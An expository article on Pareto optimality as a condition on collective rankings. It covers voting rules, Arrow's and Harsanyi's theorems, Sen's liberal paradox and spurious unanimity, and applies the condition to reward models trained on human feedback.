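# Pareto optimality as a minimal requirement on collective rankings

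## What it means for a collective ranking to respect unanimity

Pareto optimality is a condition on methods for combining several people's preferences into a collective ranking. It requires that if everyone in the group ranks one option above another, the collective ranking does too. The condition belongs to social choice theory, the field of economics and philosophy that studies how groups reach decisions from their members' views. Computer scientists have recently applied it to language models, because the usual way of training them on human feedback also merges many people's preferences into a single ranking.

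The condition has several names, including unanimity, the Pareto principle, Pareto efficiency and weak Pareto. Some of these names also refer to related ideas.

### Profiles, rules and unanimous pairs

The setting consists of options and voters. The options may be candidates, policies or a chatbot's possible answers to a question. A voter is whatever supplies a ranking of the options. This is usually a person, but it can also be a group with a settled view or a written principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* points out that the same framework covers a single decision maker who has to reconcile several criteria, with each criterion as a voter.

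Each voter i ranks the options from best to worst, possibly with ties. Three symbols describe the ranking:

- a ≻ᵢ b: voter i strictly prefers a to b.
- a ∼ᵢ b: voter i is indifferent between them.
- a ≿ᵢ b: voter i finds a at least as good as b, so one of the first two holds.

A ranking must compare every two options and be transitive, meaning that a voter who puts a above b and b above c also puts a above c. It records only the order of the options, not how strongly a voter prefers one to another.

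A profile is the list of all the voters' rankings. An aggregation rule, which economists often call a social welfare function, turns any profile into one collective ranking. We write the collective ranking with the same symbols but without the subscript (a ≻ b, a ∼ b). Two options form a unanimous pair when every voter ranks them in the same strict order.

### Weak Pareto, strong Pareto and Pareto indifference

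The basic condition, weak Pareto, concerns unanimous pairs and nothing else:

If a ≻ᵢ b for every voter i, then a ≻ b.

In work on rankings, "Pareto optimality" without further qualification normally means that if every individual ranks one alternative strictly above another, the collective ranking must too. A Pareto violation is a unanimous pair that the collective ranking reverses or ties. A tie counts because the condition requires a strict collective preference.

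Strong Pareto asks for more:

If a ≿ᵢ b for every voter i, and a ≻ⱼ b for at least one voter j, then a ≻ b.

Suppose nine members of a ten-person committee do not care which of two rooms they meet in, and the tenth prefers the one with windows. Weak Pareto does not apply, because not every member strictly prefers the same room. Strong Pareto requires the collective ranking to place the room with windows higher, because one member prefers it and no member prefers the other. Any rule that satisfies strong Pareto also satisfies weak Pareto, but not the other way round. The two conditions are equivalent when voters submit rankings without ties, because "at least as good" then always means "better" when comparing two different options.

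Pareto indifference deals with the remaining case:

If a ∼ᵢ b for every voter i, then a ∼ b.

Pareto indifference on its own gives the voters no protection, although it sounds like the mildest of the three conditions. Suppose a planner adds up everyone's satisfaction with each option and ranks the option with the lowest total first. When all the voters are indifferent between two options, the totals are equal and the planner ties them, so Pareto indifference holds. Yet the planner reverses every preference that all the voters share. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) makes the same observation about choices between lotteries, where Pareto indifference allows negative weights on individuals' utilities and therefore a collective preference opposite to everyone's.

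How much the choice of version matters depends on the setting. In *Pareto principles from Inch to Ell*, Suzumura (2001) proved that all of these principles are equivalent under a few conditions. The most demanding is that people can compensate one another with some finely divisible good, such as money. Rankings of candidates or of chatbot answers usually involve no such good, so the distinction still matters whenever voters may declare ties.

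### An example with three voters and four options

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* contains a small profile that shows most of what matters. Three voters rank four candidates, A, B, C and D, from best to worst:

- Voter 1: B, D, C, A
- Voter 2: A, B, D, C
- Voter 3: C, A, B, D

Four options make six pairs, and finding the unanimous ones means going through all six.

| Pair | Voter 1 prefers | Voter 2 prefers | Voter 3 prefers | Unanimous? |
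|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | B | A | A | no |
| A, C | C | A | C | no |
| A, D | D | A | A | no |
| B, C | B | B | C | no |
| B, D | B | B | B | yes |
| C, D | D | D | C | no |

The only unanimous pair is B over D. The collective ranking B, A, C, D passes because it puts B above D. The ranking A, C, D, B fails, and so does a ranking with A first, C last, and B and D tied between them. Half of the 24 ways to order four candidates without ties put B above D.

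The table also gives a partial ranking, in which B is above D and the other five comparisons are open. The Pareto dominance rule is the aggregation method that returns this partial ranking, leaving any two options uncompared when the voters disagree about them. A complete ranking is Pareto optimal exactly when it keeps every comparison in the partial ranking.

### An option, a ranking and a rule

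Three different things can be Pareto optimal, and authors switch freely between them. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), for instance, defines Pareto optimality for aggregation rules, then immediately illustrates it with a single choice, in which a group that unanimously prefers chocolate ice cream to vanilla should choose chocolate.

An option is Pareto optimal when no other option would be better for someone and worse for nobody. This is the usual meaning in economics, where the options are often ways of dividing up goods. In the example above, D is not Pareto optimal, because all three voters prefer B. The other three candidates are, because each is some voter's favourite and any replacement would be worse for that voter.

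A ranking is Pareto optimal for a given profile when it keeps every unanimous pair in the order everyone gave. If the voters' rankings contain no ties, such a ranking always has a Pareto optimal option at the top, since any option that all the voters preferred would have to be ranked higher. But a ranking can have a Pareto optimal option at the top without being Pareto optimal itself. The failing ranking A, C, D, B is an example, because A is Pareto optimal but D is placed above B, against the preference of every voter. Someone who needs only one winner could ignore that mistake, but it matters when the lower places have consequences, for example if A and C drop out and the choice is between D and B.

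*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) defines an aggregation rule as Pareto optimal when it returns a Pareto optimal ranking for every profile. This is a much stronger claim than saying that one ranking is Pareto optimal. Three voters who rank four candidates without ties can produce 24 × 24 × 24 = 13,824 profiles, and a violation on any one of them disqualifies the rule.

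Plurality rule, which ranks candidates by their number of first places, can produce a Pareto optimal ranking without being a Pareto optimal rule. On the profile above, A, B and C get one first place each and D gets none, so B ranks above D and the ranking is Pareto optimal. If every voter then moves A to the top and keeps the other candidates in the same order, B and D both have no first places, and plurality ties them although all three voters still prefer B to D.

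Some procedures name a winner but don't produce a ranking. The encyclopedia's article on voting methods gives a matching condition for these: if all voters rank one candidate above another, the lower one should not win. The same three voters show how a procedure can break it. A chairperson first asks them to choose between A and B, and A wins by two votes to one. A then loses to C, and C loses to D, each by two votes to one. The voters never choose directly between B and D, so D is elected even though everyone prefers B.

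Engineers use a related term, the Pareto front. A designer who wants a car to be both cheap and light can discard any design if another is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The remaining designs make up the front. Cost and weight correspond to voters, and the front is the set of all options that are Pareto optimal in the economist's sense. In the example, it consists of A, B and C. A Pareto optimal ranking orders all the options, including the poor ones, but a front does not order its members, so someone still has to choose among them.

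### From Pareto to Arrow

The condition is named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923). It became central to welfare economics after Lionel Robbins attacked the older utilitarian practice of adding up different people's happiness. Econlib's *The Poverty of Social Choice* recounts that the Pareto criterion survived this attack because we can establish that nobody objects to a change without measuring happiness or comparing one person's with another's. Economists then rebuilt their theory of markets and planning on the criterion, which they applied to options, meaning states of the economy.

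Kenneth Arrow made the Pareto principle a condition on procedures for deriving a collective ranking from people's preferences. In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), he asked which procedures could do this whatever those preferences were, and in the second edition (1963) he restated the conditions that such a procedure should meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) sets out the now-standard version, in which weak Pareto is one of five conditions. Arrow's theorem shows that no procedure can satisfy all five when there are more than two options.

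### Three voting rules

Three aggregation rules come up again and again in this subject, and all of them take complete rankings as input.

- The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option that a voter places below it, adds up the points over all voters, and ranks by the total. This amounts to ranking by average position.
- The Copeland rule ranks options by how many others they beat in a pairwise majority vote.
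- The Kemeny rule picks the ranking with the least total disagreement, where each voter who orders some pair differently from the ranking adds one to the count.

On the example profile, the Borda totals are 6 for B, 5 for A, 4 for C and 3 for D, so the ranking is B, A, C, D. Under the Copeland rule, A and B tie for first with two wins each, and C and D tie behind them with one each. The Kemeny rule gives A, B, D, C, which disagrees with voters 1 and 3 on three pairs each and with voter 2 on none, for a total of six disagreements. The three results differ in who comes first and last, but all rank B above D.

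In the example, a majority prefers A to B, a majority prefers B to C, and a majority prefers C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle rather than a ranking, which complicates any appeal to "what the majority wants". A further condition, pairwise majority consistency, requires the rule to return the majority's ranking when there is one, so it places no constraint on the rule here. Weak Pareto still applies, because it needs only the pair B and D.

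### How human feedback becomes a ranking

Reinforcement learning from human feedback adjusts a language model's behaviour after its initial training on text. People called annotators read a prompt with two possible responses and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to many such comparisons. The reward model is a function r that gives each response y to a prompt x a numerical score r(x, y). The developers then train the language model to produce responses that score highly.

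Fitting the scores takes some assumption about how they relate to people's choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which sets the chance that an annotator prefers response y to response y′ at

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Write y⁺ for the response that the annotator preferred in a comparison and y⁻ for the other one. Fitting the reward model then means choosing r to make the following sum, the Bradley–Terry loss, as small as possible over all the recorded comparisons:

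L(r) = Σ log(1 + exp(−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)))).

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the preferred response leads by two points, and about 2.13 if it trails by two. Fitting therefore raises the scores of preferred responses and lowers those of rejected ones, balancing the opposing comparisons when annotators disagree. If seven out of ten annotators prefer y to y′, and these are the only two responses to score, the loss is smallest when y leads by about 0.85 points, where the model predicts a 70% chance that y is preferred. If all ten prefer y, the loss keeps falling as the lead grows, so y ranks above y′.

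According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), the outlook behind this procedure is that annotators are interchangeable and their disagreements are noise around a shared judgment. When people actually want different things, the same calculation settles their differences, whether or not anyone intended it to. Ge and colleagues make the connection to voting explicit. The annotators are the voters, the responses are the options, and the aggregation rule is to fit the rewards and then sort the responses from highest to lowest reward, which produces a collective ranking. Ge and colleagues assume full rankings to keep the mathematics clean. Real annotators compare only some pairs, but Ge and colleagues do not regard this as a fundamental obstacle.

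We can ask of a reward model, as of a voting rule, whether it ranks one response above another whenever all the voters do. It does when there are only two responses and their scores can be chosen freely. In practice, a reward model must score a vast number of responses with one formula, so a change that improves the fit on one pair alters the scores of other responses. The simplest such formula is a linear reward, a weighted sum of a response's features with the same weights for every response. Ge and colleagues proved that fitting a linear reward in the standard way can violate Pareto optimality.

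## Why unanimity counts as a minimum, and how little it guarantees

Economists seldom argue for weak Pareto at length. Chang (2000) notes in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that they normally assume any reasonable notion of social welfare will satisfy it. Those who do defend it as a minimum give four different reasons, some stronger than others.

### The case for a minimum

Weak Pareto applies only when every voter agrees. Saunders (2006) points out in *Pareto* that because this condition is so demanding, it constrains the procedure little. If voters chose between two options at random, three voters would all agree a quarter of the time, and ten voters only once in 512 times. Real preferences are less random, but Halpern and colleagues still do not expect unanimity to be common among annotators.

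This reason is weaker than it looks, because an aggregation rule must respect every unanimous preference between two options in every possible profile, including profiles that will never occur. Arrow's theorem, set out below, shows how much this requirement implies when combined with other conditions.

A better reason is that no voter's preference supports a violation. When people disagree about a and b, we can defend either order by pointing to those who wanted it. We have no such defense for failing to rank a above b when everyone prefers a. Arrow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thought the principle beyond debate "except perhaps on a philosophy of systematically denying people whatever they want". Saunders claims more modestly that even if a is not really better than b, the group can discard b without overriding anyone's objection.

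That argument assumes that preferences are all that matters. Saunders considers one world in which sinners have 2 units of good and saints have 10, and another in which sinners have 12 and saints 11. Everyone is better off in the second world, but a person who thinks that people should get what they deserve might still choose the first. Saunders replies that a voting procedure only has to settle what to do, not identify the best world. That is a good reply for elections, but it does not help someone who reads the collective ranking as a judgment about which outcomes are better.

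The argument from objections supports strong Pareto as well as weak Pareto. If one person prefers a to b and millions are indifferent, none of the millions has a reason to object to a, so one person's preference decides how the two are ranked. Saunders acknowledges this and regards strong Pareto as controversial.

Existing voting methods give another reason to treat Pareto optimality as a minimum. Ge and colleagues write that every standard voting method satisfies it in the classical setting, where a rule may return any ranking. Halpern and colleagues conclude that a reward model that violates it falls below the baseline these methods set. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules do satisfy it, but "every" is a little too strong. Plurality can tie two options even when every voter prefers the same one, as the previous section showed. So can the veto rule, which gives an option one point from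 each voter who does not rank it last. If all voters rank a first, b second and c third, a and b tie for the win, although everyone prefers a. Neither rule ever ranks b above a when everyone prefers a, so both meet the baseline if it forbids only such reversals. The practice shows that Pareto optimality is easy to satisfy, but it doesn't show that the requirement is right.

The last reason is that Pareto follows from conditions that look weaker. Arrow did not assume it in 1951. His original theorem, as *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem Without Unanimity* (2009) recounts, used these conditions in its place, together with the requirement that the result be transitive:

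- Monotonicity: if the collective ranking has a above b, and some voters then move a up without changing the order of the other options, a stays above b.
- Non-imposition: for any two options a and b, at least one profile puts a above b in the collective ranking.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective order of a and b depends only on how each voter orders a and b.

Weak Pareto follows from non-imposition, monotonicity and independence. By non-imposition, some profile gives a collective ranking with a above b. If a is moved to the top of every voter's ranking in that profile, then by monotonicity a stays above b in the collective ranking, and all the voters now prefer a to b. By independence, the collective ranking must also put a above b for every other profile in which all the voters prefer a to b. Tanaka (2003), in *A necessary and sufficient condition for Wilson's impossibility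 theorem with strict non-imposition*, reaches the same conclusion without a separate independence condition, by using a form of monotonicity in which the other options already make no difference.

Non-imposition is weaker than Pareto, since any rule that respects unanimity ranks a above b when all voters do. Independence is not weak, and Tanaka calls it very strong and controversial. The derivation of Pareto fails without it. For example, plurality satisfies monotonicity and non-imposition but violates independence, and it can tie two candidates even when every voter prefers one to the other. The derivation therefore gives people who reject independence, as every supporter of the Borda rule must, no reason to accept Pareto.

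### Arrow's theorem

Suppose that there are at least three options and a finite number of voters, two or more. Arrow's theorem states that no aggregation rule meets all of the following conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule accepts every possible profile.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives.
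- Non-dictatorship: there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking follows on every profile.

The proof starts with the whole electorate and narrows it down to one person. A group is decisive for a over b if the collective ranking puts a above b whenever all the group's members prefer a to b, whatever the other voters think. A group that is decisive for every pair of options is simply called decisive. A dictator is a decisive group with one member.

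**Step 1: the whole electorate is decisive.** This is weak Pareto in other words.

**Step 2: power over one pair spreads to all pairs.** Suppose that a group G wins on x and y against full opposition, meaning that x ranks above y when all members of G prefer x to y and everyone else prefers y to x. Take two further options, a and b, and consider this profile:

- Members of G rank a first, then x, y and b.
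- Everyone else puts a above x, y above x, and y above b. They may order a and b in any way.

The collective ranking puts x above y by assumption. It also puts a above x and y above b by weak Pareto, because all the voters agree on both pairs. Rankings are transitive, so it must put a above b. By independence, this result depends only on how the voters order a and b, and we left that order open for everyone outside G. So G is decisive for a over b. If a or b is the same option as x or y, a shorter version of the argument works, repeated where necessary.

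**Step 3: a decisive group with several members contains a smaller one.** Split the decisive group G into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and consider this profile:

- G₁: x, y, z
- G₂: y, z, x
- Everyone else: z, x, y

All members of G prefer y to z, so the collective ranking puts y above z. If it also puts x above z, then G₁ has prevailed even though everyone else prefers z to x. If it does not, then z is at least as high as x, so y is above x, and G₂ has prevailed even though everyone else prefers x to y. In either case, one of the two parts is decisive by step 2.

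We can repeat step 3 until the decisive group has one member. That person is a dictator, which contradicts the last condition.

This proof uses weak Pareto to establish the first decisive group and, in step 2, to extend power over one pair to the others. The profile in step 2 needs only two unanimous pairs to settle the order of a and b, even though the voters may disagree about that order. The condition can therefore be strong even though unanimity is rare.

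In *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, Grossi (2021) also states the theorem positively. With three or more options and no ties on the ballots, a rule satisfies Pareto and independence if and only if it always copies the same voter's ranking.

### What remains without Pareto

Giving up Pareto to avoid a dictator gains almost nothing, as the economist Robert Wilson showed in 1972. *Complete Characterization of Functions Satisfying the Conditions of Arrow's Theorem* (Mossel and Tamuz, 2009) restates both of his results.

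The first replaces Pareto with citizens' sovereignty, which requires only that no option rank strictly above another on every profile. Three kinds of rule then satisfy the remaining requirements of domain, ordering and independence. One has a dictator. Another has an inverse dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always reverses. The third is the null rule, which ties all the options whatever the voters prefer. *Escaping Arrow's Theorem* (Holliday and Kelley, 2021) gives a version with the stricter non-imposition condition used above, which eliminates the null rule but leaves the dictator and the inverse dictator.

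Wilson's second result assumes no such condition. The rule must then sort the options into classes whose order no vote can change. Within each class of three or more options, there is again a dictator, an inverse dictator or a permanent tie. For example, a rule could always place a, b and c above d, e and f, order the first three as voter 1 does, and order the last three in the reverse of voter 2's order. This rule would accept every profile, always return a ranking and satisfy independence. A rule can use something like a majority vote only within a class of exactly two options.

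Power becomes concentrated in one person mainly because of independence and the requirement of a complete ranking, not because of Pareto. Pareto then rules out inverse dictators, permanent ties and fixed results, which almost anyone would want to exclude.

Holliday and Kelley conclude that practical voting methods have to weaken independence instead, and they illustrate the problem with two profiles of three voters:

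| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile 1 | a, b, c | b, a, c | a, b, c |
| Profile 2 | a, b, c | b, c, a | c, a, b |

Each voter orders a and b the same way in both profiles, so independence requires the same collective order of a and b. In profile 1, a rule can reasonably put a above b. In profile 2, the three options are in symmetrical positions, so a rule that treats all voters alike and all options alike has to tie them. The Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rules violate independence but satisfy Pareto, and Wilson's results suggest that this is the right choice.

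### Harsanyi's theorem

Arrow's voters report only an order. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi studied what Pareto implies when people also have preferences over lotteries, which give each outcome with some probability. He assumed that each person i has a utility function uᵢ and prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility, meaning the average utility of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. He assumed that society also ranks lotteries by the expected value of some function W. If society's ranking respects the Pareto principle, then

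W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c,

where the weights wᵢ and the constant c are fixed numbers.

Pareto indifference is enough to make social utility a weighted sum of individual utilities plus a constant. If each person's expected utility is the same under two lotteries, everyone is indifferent between them, so society must be too. Social utility therefore depends only on individual utilities. Mixing two lotteries mixes each person's expected utility, and society's, in the same proportions. A function with both properties must be a weighted sum plus a constant.

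The other versions of Pareto restrict the weights. If there is a pair of lotteries that everyone ranks in the same strict order, weak Pareto ensures that no weight is negative and at least one is positive. Strong Pareto lets us choose weights that are all positive.

The theorem does not prove utilitarianism, because it leaves the size of the weights open. Suppose person 1 gets utility 1 from option a and 0 from option b, while persons 2 and 3 each get 0 from a and 1 from b. With equal weights, b wins by 2 to 1. With a weight of 3 for person 1 and 1 for each of the others, a wins by 3 to 2. Both results are consistent with Pareto, as is a weight of 1 for person 1 and 0 for everyone else. Strong Pareto rules out the zero weights but allows weights of 0.001.

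We also cannot just demand equal weights. A utility function that represents only one person's choices among lotteries has no natural unit. If we multiply person 1's utilities by 3, they describe the same preferences, but equal weights now favour a. "Equal" has no meaning here until we can compare one person's gains with another's, and the Pareto condition provides no way to do that. The theorem also concerns one profile at a time, so the weights may change whenever anyone's preferences do, unless we add a condition that links profiles.

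A weighted sum also cannot express a concern for equality as such. Halpern and colleagues compare a response that gives every annotator a utility of 2 with another that gives 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. Both have the same unweighted total, but multiplying the utilities favours the equal response. A third response could give 1 to the first half and 3 to the second. The utilities of the equal response are exactly midway between those of the two unequal ones, so its weighted sum is also midway, whatever the weights, and can never rank above both. Ranking the equal response above both requires rejecting one of Harsanyi's premises, usually the assumption that society should maximise expected utility.

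### Is it a fairness condition?

A dictatorial rule, which copies one voter's ranking, always satisfies weak Pareto, because any preference that everyone shares is also the dictator's. In the earlier example with three voters and four candidates, every voter ranks B above D, so a rule could copy any one of their rankings and satisfy weak Pareto.

Mossel and Tamuz describe a company that ranks four alternatives and follows the chief executive wherever she has a strict preference. If she is indifferent between x and y, another executive decides. If she is indifferent between z and w, the other employees take a majority vote. This arrangement can satisfy weak Pareto, independence and social ordering. Strong Pareto would not prevent such hierarchies either. It excludes a rule that copies the dictator's ties when another voter has a preference and nobody has the opposite one, but it allows a rule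 that passes each tie down a fixed line of people until somebody has a preference.

A ranking that consistently favours one group can also satisfy weak Pareto. Suppose a town has two possible projects in its northern district, N1 and N2, and two in its southern district, S1 and S2. Every resident prefers N1 to N2 and S1 to S2, but ranks both projects in their own district above both in the other. Residents are unanimous only about those two pairs, and six of the 24 possible rankings without ties respect both preferences. One of these, N1, N2, S1, S2, matches every northerner's preferences. The council could adopt it every year without violating weak Pareto, even if one person lived in the north and a thousand in the south, because the condition takes no account of how many people are on each side once a single person disagrees.

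Amartya Sen makes a similar complaint about using Pareto optimality as a goal for society. After economists gave up comparing different people's utilities, they often asked only whether any further change could benefit everyone. Sen (1999), in *The Possibility of Social Choice*, objects that this criterion "takes no interest whatever in distributional issues", because distribution involves conflicts of interest and Pareto comparisons apply only where there are none. If one person owns everything and wants to keep it, no redistribution is a Pareto improvement.

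This is an objection to using Pareto as the only standard, and it leaves open whether Pareto should be one of several. Sen has also criticised the condition itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes weak Pareto as a vestige of what he called welfarism, the doctrine that states of society should be judged only by individual utilities. On this view, rights and equality matter only through their effect on those utilities. Sen found even the limited demand of weak Pareto morally excessive, partly because it can conflict with individual liberty.

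Writers on voting and AI classify the condition in different ways. Ge and colleagues introduce Pareto optimality among axioms for evaluating the "reasonableness (fairness)" of aggregation mechanisms, although elsewhere in the same paper they describe such axioms more broadly, as capturing consensus, fairness and economic efficiency. Halpern and colleagues speak of unanimity and Pareto efficiency, and regard a violation as a failure to use the strongest possible signal of consensus. Grossi puts Pareto among the responsiveness axioms, which concern how a rule reacts to support for an option, and keeps a separate group of equal-treatment axioms. Two of these matter most here:

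- Anonymity: if voters exchange ballots with one another, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if we exchange the names of the options on every ballot, the same exchange takes place in the result.

Grossi's classification is more accurate, because a rule can have either property without the other. A dictatorship satisfies Pareto but violates anonymity. The null rule satisfies anonymity and neutrality because it ignores all voters and all options alike, but it violates Pareto whenever every voter prefers one option to another. A Pareto violation harms the voters' shared interest without treating any of them worse than the others. Pareto is a fairness condition only in the loose sense that it is unfair to ask people for their preferences and then disregard what they all want.

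Anonymity excludes a council that counts only the town's northern ballots, which Pareto allows. With at least two voters, it also excludes every dictatorship. Non-dictatorship is a much weaker protection, since a rule that counts the ballots of two privileged voters and ignores everyone else may have no dictator. Non-dictatorship can also exclude harmless arrangements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a committee of three that decides by majority vote. One member, Zelig, always adopts the preferences of whoever sits closest to him. Every strict preference of his therefore has two votes out of three and prevails, which makes him a dictator in the technical sense even though he only follows others.

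With two options, Pareto adds little to the conditions of anonymity, neutrality and monotonicity. Grossi gives a version of a theorem by Kenneth May, under which any rule that meets these three conditions is a quota rule. An option wins if it has at least q votes, where q is more than half the number of voters, and otherwise the options tie. With 100 voters, q can be any whole number from 51 to 101. Adding Pareto excludes only the quota of 101, which no option can reach, so it does not help to choose between a simple majority and a quota of 100. If the number of voters is odd and the rule may never produce a tie, simple majority is the only rule left, which is the theorem May proved in 1952.

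Treating ballots equally does not guarantee every group a share of the top places. If eleven people live in the north of the town and ten in the south, a majority vote on each pair produces the ranking N1, N2, S1, S2. Majority voting is anonymous and neutral, and this ranking respects both unanimous pairs, but the southerners lose every comparison between the districts. To give them a share, the town would need a further condition, such as allocating places near the top to groups in proportion to their size.

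## When a unanimous preference may be set aside

A unanimous preference is not always worth enforcing, even when every ballot counts equally. People sometimes agree about a matter that only one of them has a right to settle, or support the same plan because they have different beliefs about what it will do. Anyone who tests a ranking for Pareto violations should therefore first decide whether the ranking ought to follow the agreement.

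### Sen's liberal paradox

Sen (1970), in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, imagined two people and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel notorious for its sex scenes. One of the two is a prude and the other is lewd. There are three possible outcomes:

- p: the prude reads the book.
- l: the lewd person reads it.
- o: nobody reads it.

The prude would like nobody to read the book, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it, so his ranking is o, p, l. The lewd man would enjoy the book, but he would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more, so his ranking is p, l, o.

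Suppose that society lets each person decide whether he himself reads a book. We can then work out the collective ranking one pair at a time:

1. The only difference between l and o is whether the lewd man reads. He wants to, so l ranks above o.
2. The only difference between o and p is whether the prude reads. He does not want to, so o ranks above p.
3. Both men prefer p to l, so by weak Pareto p ranks above l.

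The result is a cycle, with l above o, o above p and p above l. Whichever outcome society chooses, another ranks above it.

The problem extends beyond this book and its three options. Suppose person 1 has the final say over a and b, and person 2 over c and d. If person 1 ranks the options d, a, b, c and person 2 ranks them b, c, d, a, their rights put a above b and c above d. Both people also prefer b to c and d to a, so weak Pareto completes a cycle in which a ranks above b, b above c, c above d, and d above a. So no rule can work for every profile, satisfy weak Pareto, avoid cycles and give even two people the final say over one pair each.

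Giving up independence of irrelevant alternatives, the usual way out of Arrow's theorem, does not avoid Sen's result, because his argument does not use that condition. The Borda rule, for example, ranks p first, o second and l third. This ranking respects the one unanimous preference but goes against each man's preference about whether he himself reads.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle is unacceptable as a universal rule, although he granted that there is "something very central" in the idea that a community cannot reject what all its members prefer. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and always gave rights priority. He held that people first settle some features of the world by exercising their rights, and that a collective ranking may be used only to choose among the possibilities that remain.

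### Waiving a right by contract

In 1974 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proposed keeping Pareto and changing the account of rights. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd man promised to leave it alone, and both would prefer the result. If people may waive their rights when doing so benefits them all, p can rank first and the cycle disappears. Chang defends this solution, arguing that it would be paternalistic to stop two willing adults from making such a bargain.

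Sen objected that Gibbard always sacrifices rights when they conflict with Pareto. Chang answers that Gibbard puts a person's meddlesome preferences ahead of his private ones only if that person does so himself. Sen also pointed out that the lewd man could not be sure the prude would read the book once he had it. Chang replies that this makes p harder to reach in practice but does not show that p is worse than l.

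Either man might also refuse the bargain because he believes in minding his own business, and this objection is harder to dismiss. Chang replies that the two men then do not both prefer p, all things considered, so the refusal violates no unanimous preference. Sen answers that both might still be happier with p. Whether the two are unanimous therefore depends on whether "prefers" means "would choose" or "would enjoy more", which cannot be determined from a list of rankings.

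Gibbard's argument also depends partly on consent. A planner who has only the two rankings knows that the prude would rather read the book than see the other man read it, but not that the prude has agreed to read it. The contract may show that p is a better outcome than l, but it does not permit anyone else to impose p.

Hillinger and Lapham tried to remove the conflict by limiting liberalism to choices that do not affect other people's welfare. In reply, Sen (1971) called this restricted liberalism an "empty box". Liberals typically ask whether someone may wear a dress or express a view that others dislike. A freedom that lapses whenever somebody objects cannot settle such questions, and it adds nothing to the Pareto principle.

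Adding one committed liberal to the group would also remove the conflict. If a third voter ranks l above p because they believe people should read what they like, the preference for p over l is no longer unanimous, and the two rights produce the ranking l, o, p. This solution depends on luck, since someone has to object on liberal grounds whenever the others agree to override a right.

### Preferences about other people's affairs

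The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished personal preferences, about one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external preferences, about what other people should have. He argued that a defensible utilitarianism would count only personal preferences, because otherwise a person's chances of getting what he wants would depend on how much others respect or like him.

In Sen's example, if each man cares only about his own reading, the prude is indifferent between l and o and ranks both above p, while the lewd man ranks l first and is indifferent between o and p. Both now prefer l to p, the reverse of their original unanimous preference, so respecting this new unanimous preference no longer conflicts with anyone's rights.

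Ignoring external preferences has two serious drawbacks. These preferences include kind ones, such as wanting a friend to succeed, and the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring them undercounts the people who hold them. They are also hard to separate from personal preferences. In Dworkin's example, a white applicant might favour a segregated law school because it improves his chances of admission, because he despises black people, or for both reasons. His ranking of the schools would be the same in each case.

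Chang adopts Dworkin's distinction but would disregard an external preference only when satisfying it means imposing something on a person who objects. This rule disregards a majority's preference for driving out a minority, because the minority objects. Every unanimous preference still counts, including the one for p over l, so someone who shares Sen's view of the book example will not find the rule an improvement.

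### Agreement for incompatible reasons

People can also agree on a plan while disagreeing about what it will do. Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, use the example of a duel. Suppose that for each duellist winning has a utility of 1, not fighting has a utility of 0, and losing has a utility of −3. Each is 90% sure that he will win. The expected utility of fighting is then

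0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6

for both of them, so both prefer the duel. But they cannot both be right about their chances. If they agreed on any probability that the first man wins, he would want to fight only if it was above 75%, and his opponent only if it was below 25%.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls a unanimous preference spurious when people disagree both about how likely various results are and about which results are good, and the two disagreements offset each other. In his example, a poor country with old traditions considers a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. One group wants the bridge because they expect it to end the traditional way of life. The rest treasure that way of life and want the bridge because they expect it to bring a little convenience without threatening their traditions. Mongin argues that an international organisation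 should not treat this agreement as a reason to fund the bridge.

His argument starts with an outside observer who has to rank the options. The observer needs reasons for the ranking and may take them only from the people concerned, but a bare preference is not a reason. When those people's reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for choosing between them. The observer may still favour the bridge, but only by taking one group's side, not because both groups want it.

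Ordinary disagreements are enough to produce spurious unanimity. Mongin shows that in Leonard Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, any two people will agree spuriously on infinitely many choices if their probabilities differ at all and they rank some pair of results in opposite orders.

Mongin extends the argument to cases where everyone knows what will happen. Suppose the bridge will certainly destroy the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics value the destruction at 3 and the added comfort at −1, while sentimentalists value the destruction at −1 and the comfort at 3. Both groups gain 2 overall and want the bridge, but Mongin holds that this agreement isn't binding either.

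The argument is much weaker here. One of the duellists will regret the fight, but neither the cynics nor the sentimentalists have misjudged anything. Both groups have accepted a package, as people do in most compromises, and each gets what it wants on balance. To reject their agreement, we would have to accept Mongin's premise that satisfying preferences is not in itself a reason for anything.

### Why differing beliefs and values resist aggregation

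Even a planner willing to respect spurious agreements cannot always do so consistently. Harsanyi's weighted sum works when everyone uses the same probabilities, but not when people differ in both beliefs and values and the planner must maximise expected utility using one set of probabilities and one utility function.

A town with two residents illustrates the problem. Ann wants a library and Ben wants a swimming pool, and neither cares about the other's project. Ann thinks there is an 80% chance that tax revenue will rise next year, while Ben puts the chance at 20%.

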